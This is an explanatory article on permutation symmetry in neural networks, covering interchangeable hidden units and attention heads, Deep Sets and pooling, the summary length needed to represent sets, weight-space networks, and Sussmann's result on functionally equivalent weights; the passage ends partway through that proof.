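# Permutation symmetry in neural networks and set-input models

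## What does it mean for neurons or data points to be interchangeable?

A computation has permutation symmetry if certain objects in it can trade places without changing the result. In machine learning, those objects may be the elements of a model's input set, the neurons in one layer of a neural network, or the examples in a training set. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the neuron case in 1990, and it now appears in research on how networks train, how to compress them, and how to merge separately trained ones. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey that research in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

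A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on a collection of examples are from the right answers. Because of permutation symmetry, for almost any list of weights there are a great many others that give the same output on every input.

### Permutations, invariance and equivariance

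A permutation is a rearrangement of a list. Three objects a, b and c have six permutations: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba. With n objects, there are n choices for first place, n − 1 for second and so on, which makes n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings. Mathematicians write this product as n!, read "n factorial".

A function is permutation invariant if its output stays the same when its inputs change order. The total of a shopping bill is invariant, since 3 + 5 + 9 and 9 + 3 + 5 both equal 17. The average and the maximum are also invariant. Subtraction is not, because 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 give different results.

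A function that returns one output per object is permutation equivariant if reordering the objects reorders the outputs in the same way. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two objects, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and a function that adds up the coordinates of each. The outputs are 6 and 15. Swapping the objects changes the outputs to 15 and 6.

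One equivariant function followed by another is still equivariant, and an equivariant function followed by an invariant one is invariant. In the example, adding the two outputs gives 21 in either order. Designers of set-input models rely on these rules, most famously in *Deep Sets* (2017).

### Three sums

The symmetry arises in three places, and in all three the cause is a sum whose terms share one formula.

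A set-input model can apply the same function φ to every element and add the results, Σ φ(xᵢ). The elements might be points from a laser scan or items in a shopping basket, which have no natural order. Here the symmetry is a design choice, because a designer could also have built a model that depends on the order.

The usual training loss is an average over n examples,

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ),

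where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the right answer, θ the weights and ℓ the error on one example. Moving the third example to the five-hundredth place leaves L as it was. Most training methods compute the loss on a small random batch at each step, and then it does matter which examples land in the batch. As Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*, choosing a batch breaks the symmetry among the examples for that step but leaves the symmetry among neurons intact.

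The neurons get their symmetry from the architecture. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) computes

f(x) = Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

Each term is one hidden unit, or neuron. The unit multiplies the inputs x by its incoming weights wᵢ and adds the products to get wᵢ·x. It then applies the activation function σ, a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weights vᵢ. The number of terms, n, is the width of the layer.

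For a sum to stay the same when items trade places, its terms must differ only in the numbers that belong to each item. The sum 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ doesn't meet this condition because its coefficients depend on position, so it gives 13 for the values 3 and 5 but 11 for 5 and 3. Wang and colleagues call anything that can trade places in this way an "object", whether a training example or a hidden unit, and describe each object by m coordinates. A hidden unit with two inputs and one output has m = 3, with two incoming weights and one outgoing weight.

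### Swapping two neurons

Take a layer with two hidden units, A and B, and let σ be the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Unit A has incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight 2. Unit B has incoming weights (3, −1) and outgoing weight −1. For the input x = (1, 2):

- A computes 1·1 + 1·2 = 3. ReLU keeps the 3, and the outgoing weight turns it into 6.
- B computes 3·1 − 1·2 = 1. ReLU keeps the 1, and the outgoing weight turns it into −1.

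The output is 6 − 1 = 5. With B first and A second, it is −1 + 6 = 5. The stored weights differ, though. If the file lists the incoming weights first and then the outgoing weights, the original is (1, 1, 3, −1, 2, −1) and the swapped version is (3, −1, 1, 1, −1, 2), which differs in all six entries.

To preserve the output, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must be moved together. Exchanging only the incoming weights makes the first unit contribute 2·1 = 2 and the second −1·3 = −3, so the output drops from 5 to −1.

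Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) give the general proof in one line in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. Stack the incoming weights as the rows of a matrix W₁ and the outgoing weights as the columns of W₂, so that f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and reorders whatever it multiplies. Its transpose Pᵀ restores the old order. Replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ, and the network computes

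W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step needs σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), which says that the activation function is equivariant. It is, because it treats every coordinate alike.

Interchangeable neurons or data points can differ from each other. For the input (−1, 2), unit A contributes 2 and unit B contributes nothing, so they respond to different things, and deleting either one would change the function. They can be swapped because the layer treats all its positions alike, whatever weights are in them. Similarly, a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck can exchange rows in a dataset.

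Because neurons are interchangeable, a neuron's number carries no information. Sweeney (2026) argues in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that "which neuron is this?" has no definite answer until someone fixes an ordering. Coordinate 17 in one copy of a model may correspond to coordinate 203 in another, up to a change of sign, while both copies compute the same function.

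### How many equivalent settings

A layer of n units has n! orderings. Each gives a different list of weights unless two units are exact copies, in which case swapping them leaves the list unchanged. Ten distinct units give 10! = 3,628,800 weight settings that compute the same function. For a layer of 4,096 units, the count has 13,020 digits.

In a deep network, the units of each hidden layer can be reordered independently. Reordering a layer permutes the rows of the weight matrix before it and the columns of the matrix after it, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Layers of widths n₁, n₂ and n₃ therefore have n₁! × n₂! × n₃! possible orderings in total, which is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ for three layers of ten units. The input and output layers are excluded because their order has a meaning outside the network. For example, the first input may be the top left pixel, and the first output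 the score for "cat".

These counts include only permutations. Many networks also allow sign flips or rescalings of individual units, which enlarge the set of equivalent weights.

### Where the symmetry appears in a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream.

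Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, worked out a set of symmetries for a complete language model of this kind. Its permutations are these:

| What changes order | What has to move together | How many choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of a feed-forward layer | each unit's incoming and outgoing weights | one permutation per block |
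| Attention heads | each head's query, key, value and output weights | one permutation per block |
| Query-key coordinates inside a head | matching columns of the query and key matrices | one permutation per head |
| Value-output coordinates inside a head | matching columns of the value matrix and rows of the output matrix | one permutation per head |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it | one permutation for the whole model |
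| Entries of the vocabulary | the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores | one permutation, which also renumbers the tokens |

The feed-forward case follows the same two-layer formula. Many recent models use a gated version, in which each hidden unit multiplies two signals and so has two sets of incoming weights. Sweeney proves that the symmetry still holds in this version if both sets are permuted in the same way.

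An attention head compares tokens using two vectors per token, a query and a key, and uses the results to weight a mixture of third vectors, the values. A layer runs several heads in parallel. Code usually joins their outputs end to end and multiplies by one large matrix, but this product equals a sum with one term per head. Permuting the heads therefore "only reorders the summands", as Li and Shen (2026) put it in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, so all 479,001,600 orderings of twelve heads give the same sum.

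Inside each head, the score that compares two tokens is a sum of products of query and key coordinates, so the order of those coordinates is also arbitrary. More generally, any invertible linear transformation of the query coordinates can be undone by transforming the key coordinates.

Individual coordinates in an attention layer are interchangeable only within their own head. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 permutations that preserve the output of a layer with two heads of width four. Each head has 4! orderings of its query-key coordinates and 4! of its value-output coordinates, and the two heads can also swap, which gives 2 × (4! × 4!)². In a numerical check, moving a single coordinate from one head to the other changed the layer's output, as did reordering the queries without their keys.

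### What restricts or removes it

The symmetry is reduced when the terms of the sum have different formulas. The simplest case is a layer whose units use different activation functions. Zhao and colleagues give the condition for full permutation symmetry as applying the same scalar function to every coordinate. If five of ten units use ReLU and the other five use tanh, in general only units with the same activation function can be swapped, and the number of orderings that leave the output unchanged falls from 10! = 3,628,800 to 5! × 5! = 14,400.

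Residual connections also restrict the symmetry. Each layer computes x + F(x), which adds the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so their coordinates must be in the same order. Since every layer adds to the same stream, the same permutation must apply to the stream in every block. *GradMetaNet* (2025) calls this "symmetry tying".

Sweeney tested such stream-wide relabelings on seven pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In five of them, the test combined reordering with sign flips, which their normalization layers allow. The output scores changed by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. As a control, Sweeney added bias terms (constants added to a layer's output) to the smaller model TinyLlama and relabeled everything except those terms, which changed the scores by 10.1.

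Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values, which limits which heads are interchangeable. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) discusses this effect. Heads within a group can be swapped, and so can whole groups, but a single head cannot move to another group by itself. Eight separate heads have 8! = 40,320 orderings, while eight heads in four groups of two have only 4! × 2⁴ = 384.

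Position encodings mark where each token stands in the text. Without them, and without a mask that hides later tokens, attention is equivariant in the tokens, meaning that shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Language models need word order, so designers add position encodings to remove this symmetry.

The symmetries of an attention layer's weights depend on the type of positional encoding. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) compare two types in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed vector to each token before the attention layer and leave the layer's symmetries unchanged. Rotary encodings, which many recent models use, rotate the query and key vectors two coordinates at a time, by an angle that depends on position. Each pair rotates at its own rate, so a fast pair cannot be swapped with a slow one. Tran and colleagues prove that, under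 mild conditions that almost all weights satisfy, the only symmetries left on the query-key side are rotations and rescalings within each pair, so the coordinates there cannot be reordered. The heads can still be permuted, and so can the value-output coordinates. For two heads of width four, rotary encodings reduce the number of permutation symmetries from 663,552 to 1,152.

Lim and colleagues used two methods to remove the symmetry so that they could study networks without it. In the first, they froze some of each unit's incoming weights at random constants, in a different pattern for every unit, so that the units no longer shared one formula. This worked well only when the constants were much larger than ordinary starting weights. In the second, they replaced the activation function with one that mixes coordinates through a fixed random matrix, so that σ(Pz) no longer equals Pσ(z).

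*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists sparse networks and linear residual connections among the ordinary designs that have a similar effect. A missing connection in a sparse network amounts to a weight fixed at zero, so two units with different missing connections cannot swap freely. Lim and colleagues prove that networks with frozen weights are still universal approximators, meaning they can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired, provided the number of frozen weights per unit grows more slowly than the fourth root of the width.

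## How can a network be made indifferent to the order of its inputs?

An ordinary neural network has separate weights for every input position, so shuffling its inputs usually changes its output. Training on shuffled copies of each example weakens this dependence without removing it. To remove it, a designer can choose an architecture in which order has no effect, whatever the weights are. Manzil Zaheer and colleagues described the best-known design of this kind in *Deep Sets*. It computes

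f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)).

One network, φ, turns each element of the set X into a vector of L numbers. The model adds these vectors, and a second network, ρ, turns the total into an answer. Researchers call this form a sum decomposition, and L its latent dimension.

A sum can have any number of terms, so the same model accepts sets of different sizes. Zaheer and colleagues trained such a model to add the digits in sets of at most ten, then tested it on sets of up to 100. It generalized to the larger sets much better than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one at a time. When the digits were handwritten images, the model made about as many errors as misreading digits alone would cause. If a classifier misreads 1% of single digits, about 40% of 50-digit sets contain at least one misread digit.

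### Why a sum is enough

A plain sum loses more than the order, since 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both give 5. φ is meant to prevent this. If different sets always produce different totals, the total identifies the set, and ρ can compute from it anything that could be computed from the set. *Deep Sets* proves that such a φ exists both for elements from a countable set and for real numbers.

Suppose the elements come from a numbered catalogue, such as the products in a shop. Let c(x) be the catalogue number of x and set φ(x) = 4^(−c(x)). In base 4, product 1 becomes 0.1, product 2 becomes 0.01 and product 3 becomes 0.001. A basket with products 1 and 3 has the total 0.101, which is 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. The digits of the total show which products are in the basket, so one number (L = 1) is enough for baskets of any size.

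This code fails when elements repeat. Four copies of product 2 give 4/16 = 1/4, the same total as one copy of product 1. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues repair it in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) by assigning each product a prime number p(x) and setting φ(x) = −log p(x). Adding the logarithms multiplies the primes, and every whole number has only one factorization into primes. Two copies of product 1 and one of product 3 give 2 × 2 × 5 = 20, which no other basket can produce.

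The real numbers cannot be numbered in a list, so the second proof uses powers, with φ(x) = (x, x², …, xⁿ). Suppose two unknown numbers a and b add up to 5 and their squares add up to 13. Since (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, their product is (25 − 13)/2 = 6. They are therefore the roots of t² − 5t + 6 = (t − 2)(t − 3), so the set is {2, 3}.

The method works for any n. The Newton–Girard formulas turn the n power sums into the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the elements, and those coefficients determine the roots uniquely. For any target function f, ρ can therefore recover the set from the power sums and then apply f. Small changes in a polynomial's coefficients move its roots only slightly, so ρ is continuous whenever f is. The standard approximation theorem for neural networks requires this continuity.

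The same φ works for every f, and ρ doesn't always have to compute the roots. For example, if u, v and w are the sums of the values, squares and cubes of three numbers, then x₁x₂x₃ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ equals (u³ − 3uv + 2w)/6 + u. For {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 6, 14 and 36, and the formula gives (216 − 252 + 72)/6 + 6 = 12, which matches 1·2·3 + 1 + 2 + 3.

Practical models learn φ and ρ from data instead of using powers. *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning* (Dym and Gortler, 2022) describes power sums as a theoretical tool that practitioners do not use.

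### A layer with two coefficients

Some tasks need one output per object, such as a score for how badly each picture fits with the others. A general linear layer on n numbers computes yᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼxⱼ and has n² coefficients. The layer is equivariant only if renaming the objects leaves the table of coefficients unchanged, so θᵢⱼ must equal θ_π(i)π(j) for every permutation π.

A permutation can carry any object to any other, which makes all the diagonal coefficients θᵢᵢ equal. It can also carry any pair of different objects to any other such pair, which makes all the off-diagonal coefficients equal. It cannot carry an object paired with itself to a pair of different objects, so the two values are free to differ. With an activation function σ, the layer is therefore

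yᵢ = σ(λxᵢ + γ Σⱼ xⱼ),

where λ multiplies the element itself and γ multiplies the sum of all elements. For 100 objects, two coefficients replace 10,000. With λ = 2, γ = 1 and no activation function, the layer sends (1, 2, 3) to (8, 10, 12) and (3, 1, 2) to (12, 8, 10). If each object has several coordinates, λ and γ become matrices.

The proof that no other coefficients work assumes an activation function, such as the sigmoid, that never gives two different inputs the same output. Zaheer and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with the maximum, which worked better in some applications.

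*Deep Sets* tested equivariant layers on sets of 16 photographs of faces. Fifteen of the faces shared two attributes that the sixteenth lacked, and the network had to find the odd one out without access to the attributes. With three equivariant layers, it succeeded on 75% of the test sets. With ordinary fully connected layers of the same size, accuracy fell to about 6.3%, the rate expected from random guessing.

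### Other ways to combine the elements

The sum is one of several pooling operations, meaning operations that merge the vectors of all elements into one. The main ones differ in what they can distinguish and in what they cost:

| Pooling | What it computes | Sets it cannot tell apart | Work for 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | total of φ(xᵢ) | none, with a suitable φ | 1,000 evaluations of φ |
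| Mean | total divided by n | a set and the same set with every element doubled | 1,000 evaluations |
| Maximum | largest value in each coordinate | a set and the same set with repeats added | 1,000 evaluations |
| Janossy pooling, all orderings | average of φ over every ordering of the whole list | none, with a suitable φ | 1,000! evaluations, a number with 2,568 digits |
| Janossy pooling, pairs | average of φ over ordered pairs | none among sets of one size, with a suitable φ | 999,000 evaluations |
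| Self-attention | weighted averages, with weights from comparing pairs | a set and the same set with every element doubled | 1,000,000 comparisons |

The limits on mean and maximum pooling hold for every φ. Duplicating every element doubles both the total and the count, so the mean stays the same, and adding a copy of an element never changes the maximum. Whether this matters depends on the task. It does not matter for PointNet, an early network for three-dimensional point clouds that uses the maximum, because a point that a scanner records twice does not change the shape of the scanned object.

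The choice of pooling often makes little difference in practice. *Deep Sets* compares two networks that are identical except for their pooling, using the task of completing sets of related words. Across three vocabularies, the network with sum pooling had 48.5%, 60.0% and 53.9% of the right words among its top 1,000 suggestions, compared with 46.6%, 57.5% and 51.8% for the one with max pooling. *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that later reimplementations also got comparable results with the mean or the maximum.

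Janossy pooling, which Ryan Murphy and colleagues introduced, takes a function φ that can depend on the order of its inputs and averages it over all orderings. It can represent any permutation-invariant function f, because φ can be f, but it requires n! evaluations of φ for an input of n elements. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to reduce this computation. A model can sort the elements and use only the sorted list. It can average over a random sample of orderings, which works reasonably well but makes the model only approximately invariant. Or it can apply φ to every ordered selection of k elements instead of to the whole list.

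With k = 1, the last option is Deep Sets. With k = 2, φ receives two elements at a time, so its output can depend on how they combine. Wagstaff and colleagues give the example of judging a set of cooking ingredients. A φ that receives one ingredient at a time can score garlic and vanilla separately but cannot detect that they clash. The total may still contain enough information to detect the clash, but ρ has to learn to do so from scratch.

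Self-attention is closely related to the case k = 2, because it compares elements in pairs. The Set Transformer applies self-attention to sets by leaving out position encodings, and also uses attention for the final pooling. Instead of comparing every pair of elements, it can compare each element with a small number of learned vectors. Attention is at least as expressive as plain averaging, since equal weights turn it into a mean.

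### How long must the summary vector be?

All the information ρ receives about the set must fit into the L numbers of the total. Because the base-4 code is discontinuous, it can use one number where the power sums use n.

Applying the base-4 code to fractions requires numbering them. The fraction 1/2 might be number 2 on the list, while a fraction that differs from it in the ninth decimal place might be number ten million. The code turns the first into 1/16 and the second into practically zero, so a tiny rounding error in the input changes the total completely. A neural network with continuous activation functions cannot reproduce such a φ. No other numbering avoids the problem, because Wagstaff and colleagues prove that, for some functions on sets of fractions, every φ with L = 1 is discontinuous at every point. They also prove that one number is enough for all finite sets of real numbers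 if φ may be discontinuous, but consider this result more interesting mathematically than relevant in practice.

If φ and ρ must be continuous, the smallest L that works for every continuous permutation-invariant function of n real numbers is n. *Deep Sets* used L = n + 1 because its φ includes the zeroth power, which only counts the elements. Wagstaff and colleagues removed this power and showed that L = n is also enough for sets with fewer than n elements.

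Their proof that fewer numbers do not suffice uses the maximum as the target. Suppose continuous φ and ρ compute the maximum of any n numbers, and suppose two sets have the same total Σφ(xᵢ). Then ρ gives the same output for both, so their largest elements are equal. Now replace the largest element in both sets with the same very small number. The totals are still equal, so the new maxima, which are the original second-largest elements, are equal too. Repeating this step shows that the two sets are identical, so the total gives a continuous one-to-one map from sorted lists of n numbers into L-dimensional space. A result from topology shows that no such map exists when L is less than n, just as one cannot flatten a square onto a line without tearing it or making points coincide.

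*On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) notes a similar limit for maximum pooling. Each of the summary's L coordinates takes its value from one element, so at most L elements determine the summary. If the set has more than L distinct elements, at least one can be replaced with a copy of another without changing the summary, even though the replacement changes other properties of the set, such as its sum.

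These bounds apply to the hardest functions. The mean of n numbers needs only L = 1. Computing the exact maximum needs L = n, but a formula in *Deep Sets* approximates it to any desired accuracy with L = 2. The formula sets φ(x) = (e^(αx), x·e^(αx)), sums each component over the set, and divides the second sum by the first. This gives a weighted average that favours large elements. For the set {1, 2, 3} and α = 10, the result is 2.99995.

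Some functions do not allow this shortcut. Wagstaff and colleagues proved in 2021 that even when L is n − 1, there are functions made of flat pieces on which the model's worst error is at least as large as the error from always outputting 0.

The 2019 paper also trained Deep Sets models to find the median, with 500 runs for each combination of L and set size n. For every set size, the error fell as L grew and then levelled off. The value of L at which it levelled off rose roughly in proportion to n but stayed below n. The paper explains that the models learned to estimate the median of numbers drawn from the training distributions instead of learning a procedure for finding medians. Such an estimate takes less information than identifying the set.

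### Elements with several coordinates

Most sets in practice contain vectors, such as points in space, and power sums of each coordinate separately are no longer enough to identify the set. For example, from the sums for the points (1, 4) and (2, 3), we can recover the first coordinates {1, 2} and the second coordinates {3, 4}, but the points (1, 3) and (2, 4) give the same sums.

Summing products of coordinates resolves the ambiguity. The sum of x·y over the two points is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10 for the first set and 1·3 + 2·4 = 11 for the second. For n elements with m coordinates each, the sums of all products of up to n factors are always enough to distinguish any two sets, but there are C(n + m, m) − 1 of these sums, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 100 points in three-dimensional space, that is 176,850 sums, even though 300 numbers describe the points completely.

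*Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Zweig and Bruna, 2022) constructs a function g, a sum over all pairs of elements, that is hard for a Deep Sets model to approximate. Under the paper's conditions, the model needs an L that grows exponentially with the smaller of m and √n. With a smaller L, its mean squared error is at least 1/12, on a scale where always answering 0 has an error of 1, no matter how deep or wide φ and ρ are. A network that applies φ to pairs can approximate g as closely as desired with L = 1.

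The proof writes both the model and g in terms of products of two power sums and collects the coefficients of each in a matrix. A model with L totals gives a matrix of rank at most L, so at most L rows determine all the others. The matrix of g is diagonal with exponentially many sizeable entries, so no low-rank matrix comes close to it.

A year later, *Polynomial Width Is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-Dimensional Features* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a polynomial number is always enough. At most n⁵m² numbers are needed if φ takes powers of weighted sums of the coordinates, and at most n⁴m² if it takes exponentials of them.

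The central step of the construction is to find an anchor, a weighted sum of the coordinates that has a different value for each distinct element. If the summary records which values of each coordinate go with which values of the anchor, the coordinates of each element can be matched up again. No single choice of weights gives an anchor for every set, but for n elements with m coordinates each, a fixed list of n(n − 1)(m − 1)/2 + 1 choices in general position always contains one that does. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of elements, and at most m − 1 choices give the same value to two distinct elements, so at least one choice on the list separates every distinct pair. The summary includes every choice on the list, combined with every coordinate.

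The two results are consistent because they make different assumptions about the networks. Zweig and Bruna use complex numbers as inputs and allow only analytic activation functions, meaning functions that equal a power series. This excludes ReLU and even taking the real part of a complex number. Wang, Yang and colleagues allow any continuous ρ. Their short summary contains all the information about the set, but an analytic ρ may be unable to extract the answer from it. Zweig and Bruna had conjectured that their bound would also hold for non-analytic activation functions. The polynomial construction refutes this conjecture, and it extends to complex inputs with only a constant factor more numbers.

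Wang, Yang and colleagues say that ρ may be very complicated in practice when the summary is short, but they did not study how complicated it has to be. Pairwise networks can therefore still be the better choice for functions like g, although Zweig and Bruna did not establish whether training would find the pairwise solution.

For small sets, the polynomial construction can be longer than the list of products. With n = m = 10, the version with exponentials uses 263,900 numbers, compared with 184,755 products. But with n = m = 20, it uses about 17 million numbers, compared with about 138 billion products.

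The summary can be much shorter, since Dym and Gortler's methods lead to a bound of 2nm + 1 numbers. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*, reach the same bound with ordinary neurons. They set each coordinate of φ to σ(a·x + b) with random a and b, and prove that for suitable analytic σ, 2nm + 1 such neurons distinguish all sets of up to n elements for almost every choice of a and b. For 100 points in three-dimensional space, that is 601 numbers. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that ρ may not be continuous if the inputs range over an open region. It is continuous if the region is closed and bounded, such as a cube with its faces included.

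Sved, Nambiar and Siegel proved in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (May 2026) that these summaries are close to the shortest possible. The best general lower bound had been L ≥ n, however many coordinates the elements had. Their bound is L ≥ m(n − 1), and it holds even when φ can be designed for one particular target function with a single output. For 100 points in three-dimensional space, the smallest sufficient L therefore lies between 297 and 601.

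They confine each element to its own small box, so its position identifies it. They then hold one element still and let the other n − 1 move together over a small sphere in those elements' joint space, which has m(n − 1) dimensions. If L is less than m(n − 1), the Borsuk–Ulam theorem guarantees that two opposite points of the sphere have the same summary. Because the summary is a sum, moving the element that was held still changes both summaries by the same amount, so they stay equal wherever it is.

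We divide the sphere into regions, none of which contains two opposite points, and assign each region a different position of the remaining element. We then choose a target function that equals 1 when the moving elements are at a point in the region assigned to the remaining element's position, and 0 when they are at a point opposite one in that region. Every model with too small an L gives the same output for some pair of inputs whose correct answers are 1 and 0, so its error is at least 1/2 on one of them.

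For Janossy pooling over k elements at a time, the same method gives a weaker lower bound, which grows like the k-th root of m(n − k). The best known upper bound for general k is the one for Deep Sets, so it is not known how much pooling over pairs or triples can shorten the summary.

### Summaries that are stable

A summary can identify every set and still be hard to use if very different sets have almost the same summary. A stable encoding is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two summaries is always at least c times and at most C times the distance between the sets, for some positive constants c and C. One way to measure the distance between two sets of equal size is to pair each element of one with an element of the other and take the smallest possible total distance between partners.

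Sum pooling cannot meet this standard. *Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein Embedding for Multisets and Measures* (2025) cites a proof that no encoding based on sums or averages is bi-Lipschitz. For example, the multisets {−t, t} and {0, 0} both have the sum 0, and their sums of squares are 2t² and 0. When t = 0.01, each element differs by 0.01 but the power sums differ by only 0.0002, and the ratio of the second difference to the first shrinks as t does.

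Summing the outputs of a ReLU network φ over a set's elements cannot distinguish all sets. Because φ is piecewise linear, one can choose a point p inside a linear piece and a small t such that φ has exactly the same total over {p − t, p + t} and {p, p}. *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling* (2025) contrasts this with sums of smooth features, which can distinguish all sets but are never bi-Lipschitz. Any piecewise linear encoding that does distinguish all sets, however, is automatically bi-Lipschitz.

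A network can also be made indifferent to order by sorting, which is piecewise linear and discards only the order of a list of numbers. For elements with several coordinates, an encoder can sort many weighted sums of the coordinates and then compress the sorted lists with a linear map. According to *Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings* (2025), an encoder for n elements with m coordinates each can compress the lists to 2nm − m numbers and still distinguish different sets. For 100 points in three-dimensional space, this takes 597 numbers, slightly fewer than the 601 random neurons.

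For many applications, it is enough that small changes in the set cause only small changes in the output. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) examines this weaker property for sets of varying size. Networks with mean pooling have this property when the distance between sets is how far one set's mass must move to form the other. Networks with maximum pooling have it for the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any element to the nearest element of the other set. Networks with sum pooling can lack the property under a distance based on matching elements, but removing the bias terms from one layer restores it.

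### Networks that read other networks

The weights of a neural network can be the input of another network, called a weight-space network. Weight-space networks can predict a model's accuracy without running it, identify which of its weights to prune, or edit an image that a small network stores as a function from pixel positions to brightness. Since the order of hidden units in the input network is arbitrary, a weight-space network should treat all orderings of those units alike.

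This is harder than handling a set, because each weight matrix between two hidden layers is subject to two separate permutations. Some architectures use linear layers with shared coefficients, which extend the two-coefficient layer of Deep Sets to this larger symmetry. Others treat the input network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges, and repeatedly pass information along the edges.

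*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) proves that the prominent architectures of both kinds can approximate the same maps on the weights of plain feed-forward networks. The only exception is the Neural Functional Transformer, an attention-based design, which matches the others whenever no two units in the same hidden layer have the same bias.

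What these weight-space networks can approximate depends on the task. They can approximate any continuous target that depends only on the function the input network computes, as its accuracy does. The proof relies on a weight-space network's ability to simulate the input network on any example, so two input networks that no weight-space network can distinguish must compute the same function.

Other targets, such as the overall size of the weights or the curvature of the loss around them, depend on the weights themselves. A network that passes information along the edges cannot compute every target of this kind. Consider two layers of four units, where each unit connects to two units in the other layer, all connections have weight 1 and all biases are equal. The connections can form one ring of eight units or two separate rings of four. The weight matrix has rank 3 in the first case and rank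 2 in the second, but the network cannot distinguish the two cases because every unit has the same surroundings in both. Dayan and colleagues use a pair of this kind to prove that such networks cannot compute some permutation-invariant targets.

If all biases within each hidden layer differ, a weight-space network can sort the units by bias. This gives every reordered copy of the input the same standard order, so the network can process the sorted weights like an ordinary list. Biases are almost never exactly equal in networks with high-precision weights, but ties become more likely when developers round weights to a few bits, as Dayan and colleagues confirmed in tests.

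Editing a function is also limited by the size of the output network. Existing weight-space networks return weights for a network of the same shape as the input network, and a ReLU network of fixed size can produce only a limited number of linear pieces. If the edited image is more complicated than the original, the output network may be too small to represent it. Dayan and colleagues proved that this makes some natural edits impossible, and that a large enough architecture makes them possible.

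They then changed existing models to return eight networks instead of one and averaged their outputs. On a standard test, in which the model must thicken the strokes of handwritten digits stored as small networks, this reduced the mean squared error of a graph-based model from 0.0196 to 0.0106, which is 34% below the best earlier method's 0.0160. The larger output did not require more trainable weights in the weight-space network. The theory covers what these networks can represent, but not how easily training finds a good solution or how well that solution carries over to new inputs.

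## When do two sets of weights compute the same function?

Two weight settings are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input. Reordering the hidden units of a layer always produces an equivalent setting. Hecht-Nielsen asked whether any other changes to the weights leave the function unchanged.

The answer depends on the activation function. With tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, weights that compute the same function can differ in one way besides the order of the hidden units. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights does not change what the unit contributes. For example, 2 tanh(3x + 1) equals −2 tanh(−3x − 1).

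A network is reducible if a narrower network could compute the same function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the weights of an irreducible network with one hidden layer of tanh units can change without changing its function only by reordering the hidden units and flipping the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. Such a network with n hidden units therefore has exactly 2ⁿ × n! equivalent settings. For ten units, that is 1,024 × 3,628,800, or about 3.7 billion.

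Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, studied these copies in tanh networks with any number of layers. Permutations and sign flips only reorder the weights and change their signs, so all copies of a setting have the same sum of squared weights and lie on one sphere around the origin. A search for the best weights has to cover only a wedge of the space, which for ten hidden units is about one part in 3.7 billion. Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterized the equivalent settings of networks with one hidden layer for a much broader class of activation functions.

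### Why the function determines the weights

A tanh network with one input and one output computes

f(x) = c₀ + Σ vᵢ tanh(wᵢx + cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the bias of unit i and c₀ the bias of the output. Suppose two irreducible networks of this form agree for every x. Subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh terms and a constant that equals zero everywhere. Sussmann showed that such a sum can vanish only if terms with the same incoming weight and bias, up to a common sign, cancel each other. An irreducible network has no two units of this kind, so every unit must cancel against a unit of the other network. This pairs up the units of the two networks and makes the outgoing weights of each pair equal, again up to sign.

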